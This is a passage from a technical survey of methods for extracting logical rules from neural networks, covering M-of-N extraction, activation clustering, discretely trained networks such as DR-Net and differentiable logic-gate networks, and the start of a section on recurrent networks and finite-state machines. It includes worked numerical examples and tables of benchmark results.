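Few groups are that clearly idle, so the program also tests each group on the training examples. It sets each group's contribution to zero in turn and keeps the group if this changes the unit's state on any example. As described, the test could delete too much. If two groups can each turn the unit on and always do so together in the training data, removing either one changes nothing, so the program would delete both.

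Step 4 is necessary because averaging and deletion change when units turn on, which can raise the error well above its level at the end of training. Freezing the weights keeps those in each group equal, so the program does not have to cluster them again. Retraining is quick because usually fewer than a tenth of the connections are left and only the biases can change. But adjusting the biases cannot restore a condition that an earlier step deleted by mistake, as the rounding example shows.

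Towell and Shavlik illustrate step 6 with a unit A that is on if

5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

Trying the possible counts gives three rules:

- If 2 of {B, C, D, E}, then A.
- If 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}, then A.
- If X and Y and Z, then A.

In disjunctive normal form, the same unit takes 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. The rule "2 of {B, C, D, E}" holds only narrowly, since two of these conditions add up to 10.2. Even at a slope of 5, a logistic unit would output only 0.73 for that sum.

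The limit of 0.25 in step 1 has to suit the scale of the weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, the third stays in its own group because it differs from the others by 0.3, which exceeds the limit. The resulting rule, "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and 1 of {x₁, x₂}", is correct but longer than necessary. The weights in Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules mostly lie between 1.5 and 5, so 0.25 was much smaller relative to those weights.

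### Accuracy before and after extraction

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two DNA tasks, with 106 sequences for promoters and 1,000 for splice junctions, using ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. The biological rules they used to build the networks classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. The test accuracy of the extracted M-of-N rules did not differ significantly from that of the trained networks on either task, though the rules were slightly more accurate on splice junctions.

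The rules from subset search were clearly worse than the M-of-N rules on both tasks. Towell and Shavlik also tested C4.5, alone and in a system called LINUS that adds the original biological rules as extra inputs. The M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than either on promoters but no better on splice junctions, so the benefit of getting rules through a network depended on the task.

Extracted rules could match or beat the network they came from, even though they only approximate it. Towell and Shavlik suggest that this is because extraction removes small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. The gap between training and test accuracy was indeed smaller for the rules than for the networks. In their 1991 experiments, the rules had also beaten the networks on promoters. This advantage vanished when they changed the training to reduce overfitting, which improved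 the networks and left the rules' accuracy about the same.

A test on the monks problems supports this explanation. Towell and Shavlik built networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules, and enlarged the training set until the network and the extracted rules classified all 432 robots correctly. In all but one case, the M-of-N rules needed fewer examples than the network to do this. When only the rules were right, the network had made no errors on its training examples. But in seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second monks problem, the network could not learn even the training examples, and extraction then rarely recovered the right rules.

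The promoter rules themselves are less tidy than the name M-of-N suggests. A promoter needs two binding sites, and the eight rules for recognising these sites include five that still have weights. One of them requires that

3.0 × (matches among four nucleotides) + 1.8 × (matches among two others) > 10

This can be simplified by hand to "all four" or "three of the four and at least one of the two". Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 connections. Subset search expressed "2 of 3" as three separate rules and approximated "3 of 7" with a dozen more.

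### Clustering the activations

The M-of-N algorithm assumes that every unit is either on or off. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, used a method that also accepts graded hidden units, by replacing their activations with a few discrete values. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the pruned network and cluster the activations of each hidden unit.
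2. Replace each activation with the value for its cluster and measure the network's accuracy.
3. If the accuracy has fallen too far, divide the activations into narrower clusters and measure again.
4. List the combinations of clusters that remain, with the network's output for each.
5. Write rules from the clusters to the outputs and from the inputs to the clusters, and merge the two sets.

The same clustering can turn the internal state of a network with memory into the states of a finite-state machine. Setiono and Liu report that their rules kept the networks' high accuracy and were comparable to decision-tree rules in accuracy, number and length.

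The accuracy check in step 2 matters because activations that lie close together may have different effects. Suppose a hidden unit's activations lie near −0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and the output unit multiplies them by 4 and turns on if the result is above 1. Only 0.9 turns it on. The closest pair is 0.1 and 0.9, but merging them into 0.5 would also turn the output on for the examples at 0.1. Merging −0.9 with 0.1 is harmless, although they are further apart. Clustering by distance alone therefore needs three clusters to preserve the output, although two are enough.

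Chi2, a merging procedure that uses the classes of the examples, can find the harmless merge. Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear* (1997), applied it to hidden activations. Each distinct activation starts as its own interval, and for every pair of neighbouring intervals the program computes

χ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)² / Eᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the number of examples of class j in interval i, and Eᵢⱼ is the number to expect if both intervals had the same mix of classes. A low value means that the boundary between the intervals reveals little about the class. For example, two neighbouring intervals with 9 positive and 1 negative examples, and 8 positive and 2 negative, have a χ² of 0.39. If the second interval held 2 positive and 8 negative examples instead, χ² would be 9.9.

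The program takes the hidden units in turn, so that none has priority, and merges the pair of intervals with the lowest χ² as long as this is below a critical value. It then raises the critical value and continues. It stops merging a unit's intervals when the next merge would give examples of different classes the same combination of intervals across all the hidden units. It can remove any unit left with a single interval.

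### A heart-disease network, read layer by layer

Setiono and Liu demonstrate the whole procedure on 297 patients from the Cleveland heart-disease data. They trained a network with 26 inputs and four hidden units on 90% of the patients, then pruned it to ten connections and two hidden units. Its accuracy was 86.14% on the training data and 80.00% on the rest. Chi2 cut the first hidden unit's range at 0.77, and the second's at 0.05 and 0.47. This makes two intervals and three intervals, or at most six combinations, which Setiono and Liu describe with two rules and a default:

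- If unit 2 is in its top interval, there is no heart disease.
- If unit 1 is in its lower interval and unit 2 in its middle one, there is no heart disease.
- Otherwise, there is heart disease.

The next step is to express each hidden unit's activation intervals in terms of its inputs. Unit 1 has one input, the patient's sex, with a weight of 1.03. Its upper interval starts at an activation of 0.77, which corresponds to a weighted sum of 1.02 (the inverse tanh of 0.77), so the unit is in the upper interval for men (input 1) and the lower one for women (input 0). Unit 2 has seven inputs, and its top interval starts at a weighted sum of 0.51. Replacing the two hidden units with these conditions gives rules about patients, which had the same accuracy as the network on both the training and the test data.

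The rules for unit 2 are oblique, which means that a condition can compare a weighted sum of several measurements with a limit. Setiono and Liu make them easier to read by fixing the yes-or-no inputs and working out what remains. For men with one particular type of chest pain and the other such inputs at zero, the rule predicts no heart disease if

resting blood pressure + 21.87 × ST depression ≤ 124.97

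where ST depression is a reading from the electrocardiogram.

Two of the four printed cases simplify further. If none of the other yes-or-no inputs is on, the limit drops to 53.95 for men and 90.07 for women. No patient in the data can meet either condition, because the lowest blood pressure is 94 and ST depression is never negative. The rules therefore predict heart disease for every patient in the data who falls under these two cases. Checking each condition against the range of its inputs would have removed both inequalities.

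### Labels or the network's own answers

Retraining after rounding can use either the correct labels or the original network's outputs as targets. Training on labels lets the rounded network correct the original's mistakes, but it may make the rules less faithful to the original. To explain the original network, it is better to train on its outputs, including the wrong ones. Setiono's hidden-unit splitting does this for one unit at a time.

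The network's answers are also available for inputs that have no label. Suppose the "2 of 3" unit is the whole network, and no training example has x₃ on with exactly one of the other inputs. Rounded weights of 1, 1 and 0 with a bias of 1.5 then fit every label, so neither the training error nor further training would reveal the lost condition. Running the original network on the two missing combinations would reveal it. But if those combinations cannot occur in practice, the shorter rule "x₁ and x₂" is just as useful, and requiring fidelity to the network there only makes the rules longer.

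### Substitution and its growth

To obtain rules from inputs to outputs, a program replaces each hidden unit in the output rules with the rule for that unit. In disjunctive normal form, this can multiply the number of rules very quickly. Suppose the output is "2 of {h₁, h₂, h₃}" and each hidden unit is "2 of 3" on its own inputs. The output takes three AND rules, each combining two hidden units. Each hidden unit also takes three AND rules, so substitution gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules of four conditions. Another layer of the same kind gives 2,187 rules of eight conditions. The two-layer network needs four rules in M-of-N form with the hidden units left in place, and the three-layer network needs 13.

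Negated hidden units make the growth worse. Written as AND rules, "3 of 5" takes ten rules of three conditions each. Negating them and expanding the result into disjunctive normal form gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, one for each way of picking a false condition from every rule. Almost all of these are redundant, because "not 3 of 5" means that at least three of the five conditions are false, which again takes only ten rules. In general, "not M of N" means that at least N − M + 1 of the conditions are false. It therefore helps to simplify after each layer instead of once at the end, and to keep the rules in M-of-N form as long as possible.

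To simplify the rules, a program can delete any rule that requires both a condition and its negation, any repeated condition within a rule, and any rule that a shorter one already covers. Knowledge of the inputs allows more deletions. For example, a position in a DNA sequence holds only one nucleotide, so the program can also delete any rule that requires both A and G at the same position.

Towell and Shavlik can skip substitution because they build their networks from existing rules, so each important hidden unit starts with a name, such as that of a binding site. Their rules for promoters use these names, which keeps the rules short. This works only if training does not change what the units respond to. They found that the units' meanings were usually stable, but acknowledge that large shifts can make the rules hard to understand. They suggest that a program should at least flag for review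 any unit whose meaning has shifted a lot.

### Finding the step that failed

Testing the network immediately before and after rounding, as Blasig did with his rounded copies, reveals any jump in error. Rounding one layer at a time and comparing accuracy and fidelity at each stage helps locate the cause. If a single unit causes most of the loss, its weights probably lie near the boundary between two allowed values, like the 0.4 in the example. If many units each contribute a little, it is more likely that the allowed values do not suit the task or that the penalties stopped too early.

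Small errors can also compound over the layers. Suppose the rules for three hidden units and one output unit each agree with their units on 98% of examples. If the errors are independent, all four rules are right on only about 92% of examples. The final answer may still be correct on some of the rest, because an error in a hidden unit's rule doesn't always change the output. With graded activations, errors can also build up when each rule looks correct on its own, because the next layer depends on differences that the rules ignore. Testing each unit's rule first on the actual activations of the layer below, and then on the outputs of that layer's rules, separates the two problems.

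Substitution and logical simplification should not change any answer, so if the rules before and after substitution give different answers for an example, the program has a bug. If the number of rules grows suddenly at this stage, the cause is usually a hidden unit with too many inputs or too many intervals. That unit can be pruned, split, or kept in the final rules as an intermediate condition.

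### Tuning the rules after extraction

Rules from a network with real-valued inputs contain limits, such as the petal width of 1.66 cm in the iris rules, and these limits are seldom the best possible. Training almost stops once the activation functions are steep (see the section on penalties), so the network cannot refine the limits much further. In *A hybrid method for extraction of logical rules from data*, Duch, Adamczak and colleagues (1998) therefore used the network only to choose the relevant features and produce preliminary rules, then optimised the rules directly with a global search. They turned to fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true, only if the ordinary rules were not accurate enough.

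A search is necessary because the number of errors changes in jumps. Moving a limit slightly usually changes nothing, until one more example falls on the other side, so training has no slope to follow. *A new methodology of extraction, optimization and application of crisp and fuzzy logical rules* (Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, 2001) restores the slope by assuming that every measurement has a Gaussian error. The rule stays the same, but each case now satisfies it with some probability.

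Suppose a petal's measured width is 1.70 cm and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. The probability that the true width exceeds the rule's limit of 1.66 cm is 0.66. It is over 0.999 for a measured width of 2.00 cm and 0.27 for 1.60 cm. These probabilities change smoothly as the limit moves, so gradient methods can adjust the limit. The probability is very close to a logistic function of the measured width, with a slope of 1.7 divided by the standard deviation, or 17 per centimetre here. A sharp rule applied to uncertain measurements therefore behaves much like the smooth unit it came from, except that the slope now reflects the precision of the measurement.

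Duch and colleagues weigh accuracy against simplicity when extracting rules, and errors against rejections (cases the rules leave undecided) when optimising them. Narrowing the interval in a rule can remove wrong answers, but it also leaves more cases undecided. In medicine, an undecided case may be better than a wrong answer, because a doctor can order another test.

Tuning on the correct labels moves the rules away from the network, so their fidelity has to be measured again if they are meant to explain it. Tuning can also overfit, especially when a rule covers only a few examples, like the appendicitis rules that applied to one or two patients. The limits should therefore be chosen on one set of examples and tested on another.

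## Networks trained with discrete values from the start

Penalties pull continuous weights towards discrete values, and rounding then makes them exactly discrete. A network can instead use discrete values throughout training, so that the training error is already the error of the network that will be converted into rules. This makes backpropagation difficult because a small change in a weight often doesn't change its rounded value. For example, 0.4 and 0.41 both round to 0, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero.

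### Background weights and the straight-through estimator

The usual solution is to store each weight as a continuous value, called the background weight (or latent weight), and round it for the forward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient for the rounded value and applies it to the background weight as if there were no rounding. Bengio, Léonard and Courville described this method, the straight-through estimator, in 2013.

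The "2 of 3" unit that failed when rounded in the previous section shows how this training works. Its background weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose it is a logistic unit with a bias of 1.5. In the training example, x₁ and x₃ are on and x₂ is off, so the unit should be on.

1. The forward pass rounds the weights to 1, 1 and 0. The sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the output is 0.38.
2. With the cross-entropy error, the slope of the error with respect to the sum is 0.38 − 1 = −0.62. The weights on x₁ and x₃ receive this slope, the weight on x₂ receives zero because its input is off, and the bias receives +0.62.
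3. With a learning rate of 0.2, the background weights become 0.82, 0.70 and 0.52, and the bias becomes 1.38.
4. The next forward pass rounds the weights to 1, 1 and 1, and the unit now computes "2 of 3".

Rounding at the end of training lost x₃. With discrete values from the start, the same loss caused an error on a training example, and one update corrected it.

The slope in step 2 differs from the true slope of the error. Moving the third background weight from 0.40 to 0.45 changes nothing, while moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output abruptly. The estimator's gradient is calculated as if both changes were gradual, so it is biased, meaning wrong on average as well as for single examples. Weights near a boundary can also flip back and forth. For example, an update of −0.03 would return the third weight to 0.49 and delete the condition again.

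The same technique can switch whole units on and off. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) sets each switch to 0 or 1 in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p) in the backward pass, where p is the probability that the switch is on. When p is close to 0 or 1, this factor is close to zero, so the switch hardly learns, like a saturated logistic unit.

### Decision-rule networks

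Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, built a two-layer network that has the form of a DNF formula from the start. Each unit in the first layer is an AND rule, and the single output unit is an OR. They call it DR-Net. With inputs of 0 and 1, a rule unit computes

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of its positive weights) + 1

and is on only if y equals 1. Suppose the weights are 0.8 on x₁, −0.3 on x₂ and 0 on x₃. If x₁ is on and x₂ is off, y is 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = 1. If x₂ is on as well, y falls to 0.7, and if both are off, it is 0.2. The unit therefore computes "x₁ and not x₂". In general, y is 1 minus the sizes of the weights on all unmet conditions.

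Only the signs of the weights affect the rule, so the weights never need rounding to a common size. Their sizes still matter during training because they affect y, and the straight-through gradient is zero whenever y is negative. An example that violates both conditions gives y = −0.1 and so has no influence on this rule, but an example that violates only one can still change it.

A weight of 0.001 is as much a condition as a weight of 0.8, which makes exact zeros essential. Qiao and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a mask that is either 0 or 1, and training adjusts the probability that the mask is 1. The output unit has masks in place of weights, so a mask of 0 there removes a whole rule. The penalty on the masks is

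(1/m) Σⱼ qⱼ (1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ)

where m is the number of rule units, qⱼ is the probability that rule j stays, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that it keeps condition i. A rule that stays with probability 0.9 and has conditions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 contributes 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 before the division by m. If the rule's own probability drops to 0.1, the contribution is 0.24. Unlike weight decay, this penalty directly measures the size of the rule set, meaning the number of rules plus the number of conditions.

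Training alternates between the two layers, changing only the rules for 1,000 passes through the data, then only the selection of rules for the next 1,000, and so on up to 10,000 passes. Qiao and colleagues found this more effective than training both layers together. Because the activations are already discrete, the only remaining step is to decide the value of any mask whose probability is still far from 0 and 1, and no retraining follows.

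The table compares a network of 50 rule units with three programs that learn rules directly from the data and with an ordinary neural network. It gives test accuracy and, after the comma, rule-set size for telescope signals (magic), census incomes (adult) and credit applications (heloc).

| Method | Magic | Adult | Heloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-Net | 84.42%, 109 | 82.97%, 86 | 69.71%, 14 |
| Column generation | 83.68%, 113 | 82.67%, 120 | 68.65%, 3 |
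| Bayesian rule sets | 81.44%, 40 | 79.35%, 17 | 69.42%, 17 |
| RIPPER | 82.22%, 189 | 81.67%, 118 | 69.67%, 73 |
| Six-layer network | 87.07% | 84.33% | 70.64% |

DR-Net has the most accurate rules in all three columns, but its lead on heloc is far smaller than the standard error of about one point. On the census data, it produced about six rules, averaging 13.5 conditions each. Column generation, which builds rules by integer programming, produced about 25 rules with fewer than four conditions each. DR-Net's penalty gives a rule and a condition equal weight, so it does not favour short rules. Qiao and colleagues suggest a different penalty for readers who prefer them.

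### Neural DNF layers

DR-Net units are strict ANDs from the first step. A strict AND of many conditions is almost never on at the start, so it has few examples to learn from. Cingillioglu and Russo's neural DNF layers, which they introduced in 2021 as part of a system called pix2rule, reach the same form gradually. The inputs are −1 for false and 1 for true, the activation function is tanh, and each unit adds to its weighted sum the term

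δ (max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|)

The factor δ starts near 0 and moves to 1 for an AND unit or to −1 for an OR unit. For a unit with three weights of 2, the extra term is zero at δ = 0, and the unit is on when at least two conditions are true. At δ = 1 the term is −4, so three true conditions give a total of 2 and two give −2, which makes the unit an AND. At δ = −1 the term is +4, and one true condition is enough. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the unit changes from "2 of 3" to "3 of 3" when δ passes 0.5.

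This example is simple because its weights are equal. At δ = 1, the total is the largest weight minus twice the sizes of all weights on unmet conditions. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the unit stays on when only the third condition fails, because 3 − 2 = 1. A single unmet condition switches the unit off only if its weight is more than half the largest, although several unmet conditions with small weights can switch it off together. The first section described the same problem with small weights, and the same remedy applies here. After training, a program prunes the weights that accuracy does not depend on, then applies a threshold that sets the rest to a common size. If that size is 6, the total is 6 when every condition holds and −6 or less otherwise, so tanh is practically at 1 or −1.

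Neural DNF layers have a logical form, but their weights and activations are continuous during training, so they are closer to the penalty methods than to DR-Net. Applying the threshold can lower accuracy, and the lost accuracy is not recovered without further training.

### Truth-table networks

If a unit has few enough inputs, a program can test every combination of them, and the unit's weights don't need to be rounded. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) limits each block of its network to nine binary inputs and one binary output, though a block can contain several layers with real-valued weights. After training, a program runs all 2⁹ = 512 input combinations through each block, records the outputs in a truth table, and uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm to find the shortest equivalent DNF formula. This leaves the weights unchanged,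 so there is no discretisation gap and no need to retrain.

One of their examples has a block with four inputs that is on for only one of the 16 combinations, the one where the first three inputs are off and the last is on. The block slides along the list of features, as a filter in an image network slides across pixels, so one formula produces several rules. For the features "university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK", it gives

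born in the UK, and not university, and not married, and not born in the US.

The last condition is unnecessary, because nobody is born in both countries. Benamira and colleagues mark such impossible combinations in the table as "don't care", which lets the algorithm assign them whichever output makes the formula shorter. The rule then has three conditions.

A block can learn any function of its inputs, not only threshold functions. But some functions that are easy to list, such as parity, are still long when written in DNF. The final layer also takes a weighted sum of the rules, so the prediction depends on a total score instead of a single rule.

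Benamira and colleagues report that their method performed at least as well as most other interpretable models, including decision trees and linear models, and comparably to an ordinary deep network on two data sets. Among rule-based models, only generalised linear rule models offered a better balance of performance and complexity. On two DNA data sets with more than 20,000 features each, the method produced about 1,000 and 9,000 rules, and nobody is likely to read 9,000 rules. The rules do reproduce the network exactly until an optional last step merges those that usually agree, which can reduce accuracy.

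### Differentiable logic-gate networks

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen (2022) proposed networks made only of two-input logic gates. The truth table for such a gate has four rows, each ending in 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR, XOR ("one or the other but not both"), copies of one input and the constants 0 and 1. Petersen designed the networks for speed, and the finished network classifies more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

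Each unit has two inputs, a and b, which in the original design come from randomly chosen units in the previous layer and never change. What training adjusts is the choice of gate. The unit stores 16 numbers z₁, …, z₁₆ and turns them into probabilities, so that its output during training is a mixture:

output = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ(a, b), where pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Each gate needs a version that accepts values between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. After training, every unit keeps only its most likely gate. Each class has a group of gates in the final layer, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most active gates.

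The discretisation gap arises because a unit's most likely gate can give a different output from the mixture of gates used in training. Suppose a unit gives AND a probability of 0.4, OR 0.35 and "copy a" 0.25. With a on and b off, AND outputs 0 while the other two output 1, so the mixture is 0.6. The finished unit uses only AND and outputs 0, although the layers above it learned to work with 0.6. *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) calls this the selection gap and separates it from a computation gap, which arises when inputs such as pixel brightness lie between 0 and 1 but the finished gates accept only 0 or 1. If the inputs are already binary, only the selection gap remains.

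Ordinary retraining cannot easily repair this. In other networks, one can fix the structure and then retrain the weights, but Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a gate has no weights to retrain.

### How large the gap is

On easy tasks, networks lose little accuracy when each unit is reduced to a single gate. Yousefi and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 64,000 gates per layer on eight image collections. The reduction lowered test accuracy from 98.33% to 98.16% on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 52.04% to 50.72% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The largest loss was 3.05 points, on the training examples of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These figures largely agree with *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), which describes the loss as minimal.

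Deeper networks have a larger gap, and it takes longer to shrink. In a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, Yousefi and colleagues found that 49.81% of the gates were "unused", meaning that the 16 probabilities were still about as spread out as in an untrained unit. Most were in the early layers. For such units, keeping the most likely gate is close to picking one at random.

The remedy is to choose a single gate in every forward pass. The method adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the 16 stored values and uses the gate with the highest total, which selects each gate with exactly its probability pᵢ. The backward pass uses the gradient of the mixture, so this is another straight-through estimator. The method reduced the gap by 98%, eliminated unused gates, and reached the ordinary network's best accuracy in less than a quarter of the time.

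Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the noise, which they show favours flat regions of the error surface, where small changes in the parameters barely increase the error. Kim disputes this and tested noise and single-gate selection separately, using six-layer networks and binary images of digits. The table gives the gap in percentage points at the highest of five temperatures. The stored values are divided by the temperature before they become probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

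| Forward pass | Noise | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | No | 24 | 0.6 |
| Mixture | Yes | 40 | 2.1 |
| Single gate | No | 0 | 0 |
| Single gate | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Noise widened the gap in the mixture networks, and using a single gate removed it with or without noise. This is strong evidence for Kim's explanation, at least on this task. But most of the gap had disappeared by the end of training, so the figures of 24 and 40 matter mainly to someone who stops training early.

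Later designs also apply the estimator to the wiring. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) and *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) both describe networks that learn which inputs each gate receives, and that use the highest-scoring connection and the highest-scoring gate in the forward pass. The circuit used during training is therefore identical to the finished one, so the gap is zero.

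### Unstable training and missing gradients

A gap of zero does not mean that the discrete network is accurate. In Kim's experiments, single-gate selection with noise reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits at moderate temperatures, but only about 50% at the lowest. Its worst result on CIFAR-10 was 18.9%. Without noise, the worst results were 97.1% on handwritten digits and 50.9% on CIFAR-10. When noise is used at a low temperature, nearly all of the gradient goes to the gate that the noise happened to select, so an unlucky early choice reinforces itself.

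The forward pass does not need a particular temperature to pick the highest-scoring gate, so the temperature of the backward pass can change freely. Kim's method, CAGE, ties it to the average probability c of the likeliest gate:

temperature = 3 − 2.5 × (c − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16)

At the start, c is about 0.25, the temperature is 2.5, and many gates share the gradient. When c is 0.9, the temperature is about 0.8. With CAGE, the worst results rose to at least 98% on digits and 57.6% on CIFAR-10. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already used separate temperatures for the forward and backward passes to avoid "dead" gates that never receive a gradient.

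The mixture has its own gradient problem. Every gate has a negation among the 16, such as NAND for AND, and the two respond to an input in opposite ways. If all 16 gates are equally likely, these responses cancel exactly and no error signal passes through the unit. Kim (2026) proves this in *Fitting Multilinear Polynomials for Logic Gate Networks* and reports a drop of 37.3 percentage points in accuracy for mixture networks on CIFAR-10 at 12 layers. The drop may partly reflect short training. Kim's main runs on this data set lasted 50,000 steps, while the 12-layer networks of Yousefi and colleagues needed at least 440,000 steps to come within a percentage point of their best accuracy, even with noise.

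Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, blame the 16 stored numbers for both vanishing gradients and rounding errors, and store only four per unit. They report 8.5 times fewer training steps and stable accuracy on CIFAR-100. Kim also uses four numbers but writes each gate as a polynomial:

g(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

AND has the coefficients (0, 0, 0, 1) and OR has (0, 1, 1, −1). The unit stores four continuous coefficients, and the forward pass replaces them with those of the nearest gate. Under the straight-through rule, the gradient for the last coefficient, c₃, is proportional to the product of the inputs, ab. It is therefore updated only on examples with both inputs on, about a quarter of the total if the inputs are random, even though c₃ distinguishes AND from OR. Kim's second version trains with an average of all 16 gates, weighted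 by how close each is to the stored coefficients, so every example can influence c₃. It rounds only at the end of training.

### Freezing gates during training

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that rounding each unit to its most likely gate can give a wrong answer even when each of those gates has a probability of 95%. For example, if the outputs of 100 units are added up, and each unit has a probability of 0.95 for the constant 0 and 0.05 for the constant 1, the mixture outputs add up to 5, which may be the right answer. Rounding every unit gives 0, although setting any five units to 1 would have kept the answer at 5. With more units, the total error can stay the same even when the probability of each unit's most likely gate is arbitrarily close to 1.

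Gerlach then tested whether it helps to freeze the gates before training ends, so that the network can adapt. One version freezes all gates at a chosen step. Another freezes each gate once doing so should reduce the error, based on the gradient. The table gives the finished networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two sizes of a compact design and one small tree-shaped design.

| Method | Compact, small | Compact, medium | Tree, small |
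|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding at the end | 64.63% | 67.67% | 59.29% |
| Freezing all gates at once | 66.41% | 69.26% | 60.50% |
| Freezing gate by gate | 66.25% | 69.34% | 60.76% |
| CAGE | 63.32% | 68.23% | 59.98% |

Freezing early scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than rounding at the end, and choosing when to freeze each gate separately made almost no difference. Gerlach attributes the gain to continued training with discrete values, which agrees with the older finding that retraining recovers accuracy after rounding. CAGE had a selection gap of zero but did worse than rounding at the end on the small compact network.

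### Discrete training or penalties

None of these papers compares its method with a penalty on weight values such as Blasig's or Duch's. The closest evidence comes from Kim's two polynomial versions, since one is discrete throughout and the other, like a penalty method, is continuous until the end. The continuous version had a higher average accuracy on all seven data sets, with 28.37% against 24.02% on CIFAR-100 and 58.97% against 56.02% on CIFAR-10. Rounding it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on six of the data sets and at most one point on the seventh. The biased gradients in the discrete version therefore reduced accuracy more than rounding the continuous version did.

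This result covers one architecture and one kind of gate, and a penalty method with poorly chosen settings can lose far more accuracy in rounding, as the earlier sections showed. With discrete training, however, the accuracy measured during training is that of the rules themselves, so a failure is visible while there is still time to correct it. Gerlach's results suggest a compromise of training with continuous values first, fixing the discrete ones well before the end, and then continuing to train.

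Discrete training replaces the penalties that pull weights to particular values, but it does not keep the rules few or short. DR-Net needs its penalty on masks to do that, and ordinary logic-gate networks have no such penalty.

### Whether anyone can read a circuit of gates

Each unit in a logic-gate network computes a named logical function, so single gates are easy to interpret. Kim describes the networks as inherently interpretable for this reason, but interpretable gates don't necessarily make the whole network interpretable. The network in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, which would take almost two years to read at one gate per second.

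Smaller tasks are more instructive because earlier methods solved some of them with short rules. On splice junctions, Kim's best network classified 97.20% of cases correctly and Blasig's 93.25%, although the two may have used different splits of the data. Each of Blasig's three hidden units can be described in a sentence, whereas Kim's network had six layers of 4,000 gates each. A gate in the last layer can depend on 64 inputs, and the network chooses among the three classes by comparing the number of active gates in groups of about 1,333.

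In the second monks problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value. Kim's best network for this problem had 816 gates and classified 86.06% of cases correctly. Each gate is exact and easy to name, but together they neither express the rule nor reproduce it reliably. Counting to two takes many two-input gates but only one M-of-N condition.

Some gates in a trained circuit are superfluous. Yousefi and colleagues found that the last layer of their network consisted mostly of gates that always output 1, and other gates just copy an input. Standard circuit simplification can remove both kinds. A circuit is most likely to be readable when the underlying rule is small and local. For example, Yousefi and colleagues cite a 2025 project that used logic-gate networks to recover the rules of cellular automata, grids in which each cell's next state depends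 only on its neighbours. For larger tasks, a logic-gate network is exact but not concise. A program can check its behaviour or translate it into hardware, but a person who wants rules still has to limit the number of gates during training or extract a shorter description afterwards.

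## Recurrent networks and finite-state machines

The networks in the previous sections receive a whole case at once, such as the letters at 60 positions of a DNA sequence. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It stores a vector of hidden activations, called its state, and computes each new state from the previous state and the current input:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Another function turns the recurrent network's state into an output. Rules for the network have to describe how its state changes, which a finite-state machine does. The machine has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. If the machine recognises a language (a set of strings), some of its states are accepting, and a string belongs to the language if the machine ends in one of them after reading it.

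Seven languages of 0s and 1s that Tomita published in 1982 serve as standard tests. The fourth contains every string without "000", and its smallest machine has four states:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the string does not end in 0 | B | A | Yes |
| B: it ends in one 0 | C | A | Yes |
| C: it ends in two 0s | D | A | Yes |
| D: "000" has occurred | D | D | No |

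A finite-state machine can be written as a table of rules, such as "if the state is B and the next symbol is 0, go to C". A program can extract such a table from a network by running the network on many strings, clustering its hidden states and recording which cluster follows which after each symbol. A minimisation algorithm then merges states that give the same outputs for every possible continuation. The table stays small only if the network's hidden states keep returning to the same few points.

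### How a continuous state drifts

Suppose a single logistic unit has to hold one bit, on or off, while the network reads irrelevant symbols. It receives only its own previous activation, multiplies it by a weight w and subtracts w/2:

hₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−w(hₜ₋₁ − 0.5)))

With w at 3 and a starting value of 1, the activation is 0.59 after five steps, 0.52 after ten and 0.501 after twenty. From a starting value of 0, it is 0.41, 0.48 and 0.499. An output unit can easily separate the two cases after five symbols, but after twenty they are almost identical. With w at 6, the unit settles at 0.93 from a start of 1 and at 0.07 from a start of 0. The two cases stay separate only when w is above 4, because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than 1/4.

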